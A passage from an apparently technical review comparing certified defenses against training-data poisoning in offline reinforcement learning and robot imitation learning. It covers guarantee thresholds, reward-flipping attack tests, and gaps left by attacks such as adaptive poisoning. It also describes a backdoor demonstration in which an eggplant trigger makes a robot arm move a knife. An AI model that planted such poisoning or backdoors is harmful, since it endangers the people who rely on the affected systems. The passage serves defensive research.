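The advantage in Freeway also depends on the more precise privacy calculation. With the ordinary calculation, the average trajectory thresholds at the three noise levels drop to 0.3, 0.7 and 20.0, so only the highest level beats COPA. In Breakout, the average threshold under the ordinary calculation is at most 0.1.

COPA's average threshold also changed between the original experiments and these, falling from 16.8 to 10.1 in Freeway and rising from 2.1 to 6.6 in Breakout. If the new version used the smaller Freeway dataset described below, each subpolicy learned from about 20 trajectories instead of 2,400. That could explain the lower threshold in Freeway, but not the higher one in Breakout.

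### The comparison of 7.17% with 0.008%

In their most striking claim, Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees at least half the return in Freeway with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, while COPA can do so only up to 0.008%. The first figure is about 900 times the second, but the experiments behind them differ in almost every respect.

| | Noise method | COPA |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories in the Freeway dataset | 976 | 121,892 |
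| Changes tolerated | about 70 | about 10 |
| Changes counted for one replacement | 1 | 2 |
| Episode length | 2,000 steps | 400 steps |
| Guaranteed quantity | expected return | return of one repeatable episode |
| Certainty | 99.9% confidence | no chance of error |

Most of the difference comes from dataset size. COPA's 0.008% is about 10 of its original 121,892 trajectories. In the newer dataset of 976, the same percentage would be less than a tenth of one trajectory, so no method could tolerate exactly that share. Measured in trajectories, the noise method's tolerance is about seven times COPA's. In Breakout, the published figures are 2.05% for the noise method, or about 75 of 3,648 trajectories, and 0.0075% for COPA, or about 16 of 209,049, which is a factor of nearly five in trajectories.

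The percentage has some meaning for the noise method because the number of changes it tolerates could grow with the dataset, though nobody has tested it on a Freeway dataset as large as COPA's. With the same batch size, training on a larger dataset uses each trajectory less often, which reduces the privacy loss from one change. COPA's threshold for an action cannot exceed 25 with 50 parts, however much data the developer has.

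The difference in counting replacements seems to favor COPA. Its highest threshold in the new Breakout test is 25, the most that 50 votes allow in COPA's own units, so Liu and colleagues apparently did not halve its figures to match their own way of counting. However, the noise method may need the same correction. Adding or deleting a clipped record shifts the total by at most C, but replacing one can shift it by 2C, and the standard privacy calculations for these training methods cover additions and deletions. Unless Liu and colleagues adjusted for this, a replacement counts as two changes under either method.

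The returns are even harder to compare. COPA's search has to stop early, so the highest return it can certify is 5 in Freeway and 2 in Breakout, and a one-point drop is a large share of either. The noise method improves on COPA by covering full episodes and not requiring a deterministic game. Its 50% is probably a share of the noisy policy's own clean return. At noise level 3, half of that return is 8.0, or 40% of the 20.1 from ordinary training.

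### Tests against actual attacks

Liu and colleagues also attacked their method on HalfCheetah, using policies trained with IQL. Policies from ordinary training earned 96.5, and those trained at noise level 2 earned 87.0. The attacks changed the rewards in some of the 2,000 trajectories, either replacing them with random numbers between −1 and 1 or reversing their signs.

| Attack | Trajectories poisoned | Average return | Lowest return in 150 runs | Guaranteed return |
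|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 10% | 79.7 | 76.5 | 48.8 |
| Random rewards | 20% | 75.9 | 72.0 | 23.2 |
| Reversed rewards | 10% | 68.5 | 61.3 | 48.8 |
| Reversed rewards | 20% | 61.0 | 56.4 | 23.2 |

Every result was well above the guarantee, which may mean that the bound is loose or that the attacks were weak. Both attacks changed only rewards, and neither was designed to defeat the defense. Pessimistic algorithms such as IQL can often learn a reasonable policy from false rewards, so attacks that altered actions or next states would have been a harder test.

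The experiment didn't compare the noise-trained policy with ordinary IQL under the same attacks, so it doesn't show that the noise helped. In tests by Xu, Gumaste and Singh, reversing a random 30% of rewards lowered ordinary TD3+BC's score by only about one point on HalfCheetah medium-expert. Those tests used a different algorithm and a different choice of rewards, but the small drop means that a policy trained without noise might have done as well or better. The experiment also didn't test any backdoor attacks.

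### What both certificates leave uncovered

Both guarantees hold only up to a stated number of changes. BAFFLE makes too many edits for COPA's guarantee to cover. In a dataset of two million transitions, it would make 200,000 edits, while the highest transition threshold in any test of the noise method was 200.

Neither certificate applies if the attacker can change the training program, so neither covers attacks such as TrojanTO and Sparse Poison, in which the attacker distributes a finished model. Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on COPA when an attacker can change the training program or alter a large number of trajectories. COPA's hash can be public, but the noise method's probabilistic guarantee requires that the attacker chose the poisoned data without knowing the noise, so a developer who publishes the random seed in advance could lose the protection.

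A certificate also does not show that the policy is good. A COPA certificate, for example, could guarantee that a car would keep going when a child stepped into the road. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about classifiers. Its four authors also helped develop the noise method. Their example is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, which would be certified everywhere but wrong most of the time. The paper mainly discusses attacks on inputs after training, but the argument applies equally to poisoned data. If the original demonstrations were bad, a high threshold only means that the bad behavior is stable.

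Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a developer can act on. For example, a car could slow down or hand control to a person in states with low thresholds. They also recommend restricting access to certificates, because an attacker can use them to find weak points.

Certificates also leave a gap when a developer retrains the policy regularly. *Certifying Robustness to Adaptive Data Poisoning* points out that existing certificates assume the attacker alters a fixed dataset once. If a company adds new user data every month, an attacker can observe each version of the policy and adjust the next batch of poisoned records. A guarantee for one training run does not cover the combined effect of poisoning across several runs.

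### Behavior cloning and robot models

No published certificate appears to give a computed poisoning threshold for a behavior-cloned policy or a vision-language-action model. The nearest result is a theorem in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022). The paper's method, Robust Behavior Cloning, splits the state-action pairs into small random batches and trains on the batch with the median loss instead of on the average loss over all batches.

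If a share ε of the pairs is corrupt, each batch can contain at most 1/(3ε) pairs. With 50 corrupt pairs out of 1,000, ε is 5% and the limit is 6.7. Splitting the data into batches of five gives 200 batches, and the corrupt pairs can affect at most 50 of them, so the median stays close to the loss on clean data. To handle arbitrary errors, the method compares two policies on every batch. One is trained to achieve a lower loss than the other, and both have to approach the expert to do well.

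The theorem bounds the average squared distance between the learned policy and the expert by a constant times

log(|Π|/p)/N + τ,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, p sets the probability that the bound fails, and N is the number of pairs. The term τ includes a part that grows in proportion to ε and another that depends on how well the program solves the optimization problem. The constant is unspecified, so a developer cannot turn the bound into a number. It also assumes that the expert's policy is one of a finite set of candidates, and it averages over the states that the expert visits. A triggered state that the expert never met is not covered.

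In practice, Liu, Tang and colleagues use an approximate training procedure. Its performance in a version of Hopper barely changed when up to 20% of the demonstration data was corrupted, while ordinary behavior cloning failed.

The noise method's proof doesn't require the learner to use rewards, so a developer could in principle train a policy by behavioral cloning with noise and apply the same bound to its return in a simulator. This is difficult with a robot dataset of a few hundred demonstrations, because training uses each one many times, which weakens the privacy guarantee or requires more noise. The developer would also need to train the model 50 times, which is expensive for a model with billions of parameters.

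Another type of certificate, for models that take images and language, covers only changes to the input after training. It is computed by adding noise to the input many times and checking how often the answer stays the same. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), the standard version needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for large robot models. Even a version that needed less computation would not limit the effect of poisoned demonstrations.

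Guo and colleagues, who developed State Backdoor, leave effective defenses for robot models to future research. *TMT* (2026) proposes detecting backdoors while the robot is running, including on tasks unavailable when the detector was built. In one of its demonstrations, which uses the GoBA attack, a real robot arm was instructed to put a carrot in a pot. An eggplant on the table acted as the trigger, and the arm instead picked up a knife and moved it toward the middle of the workspace.
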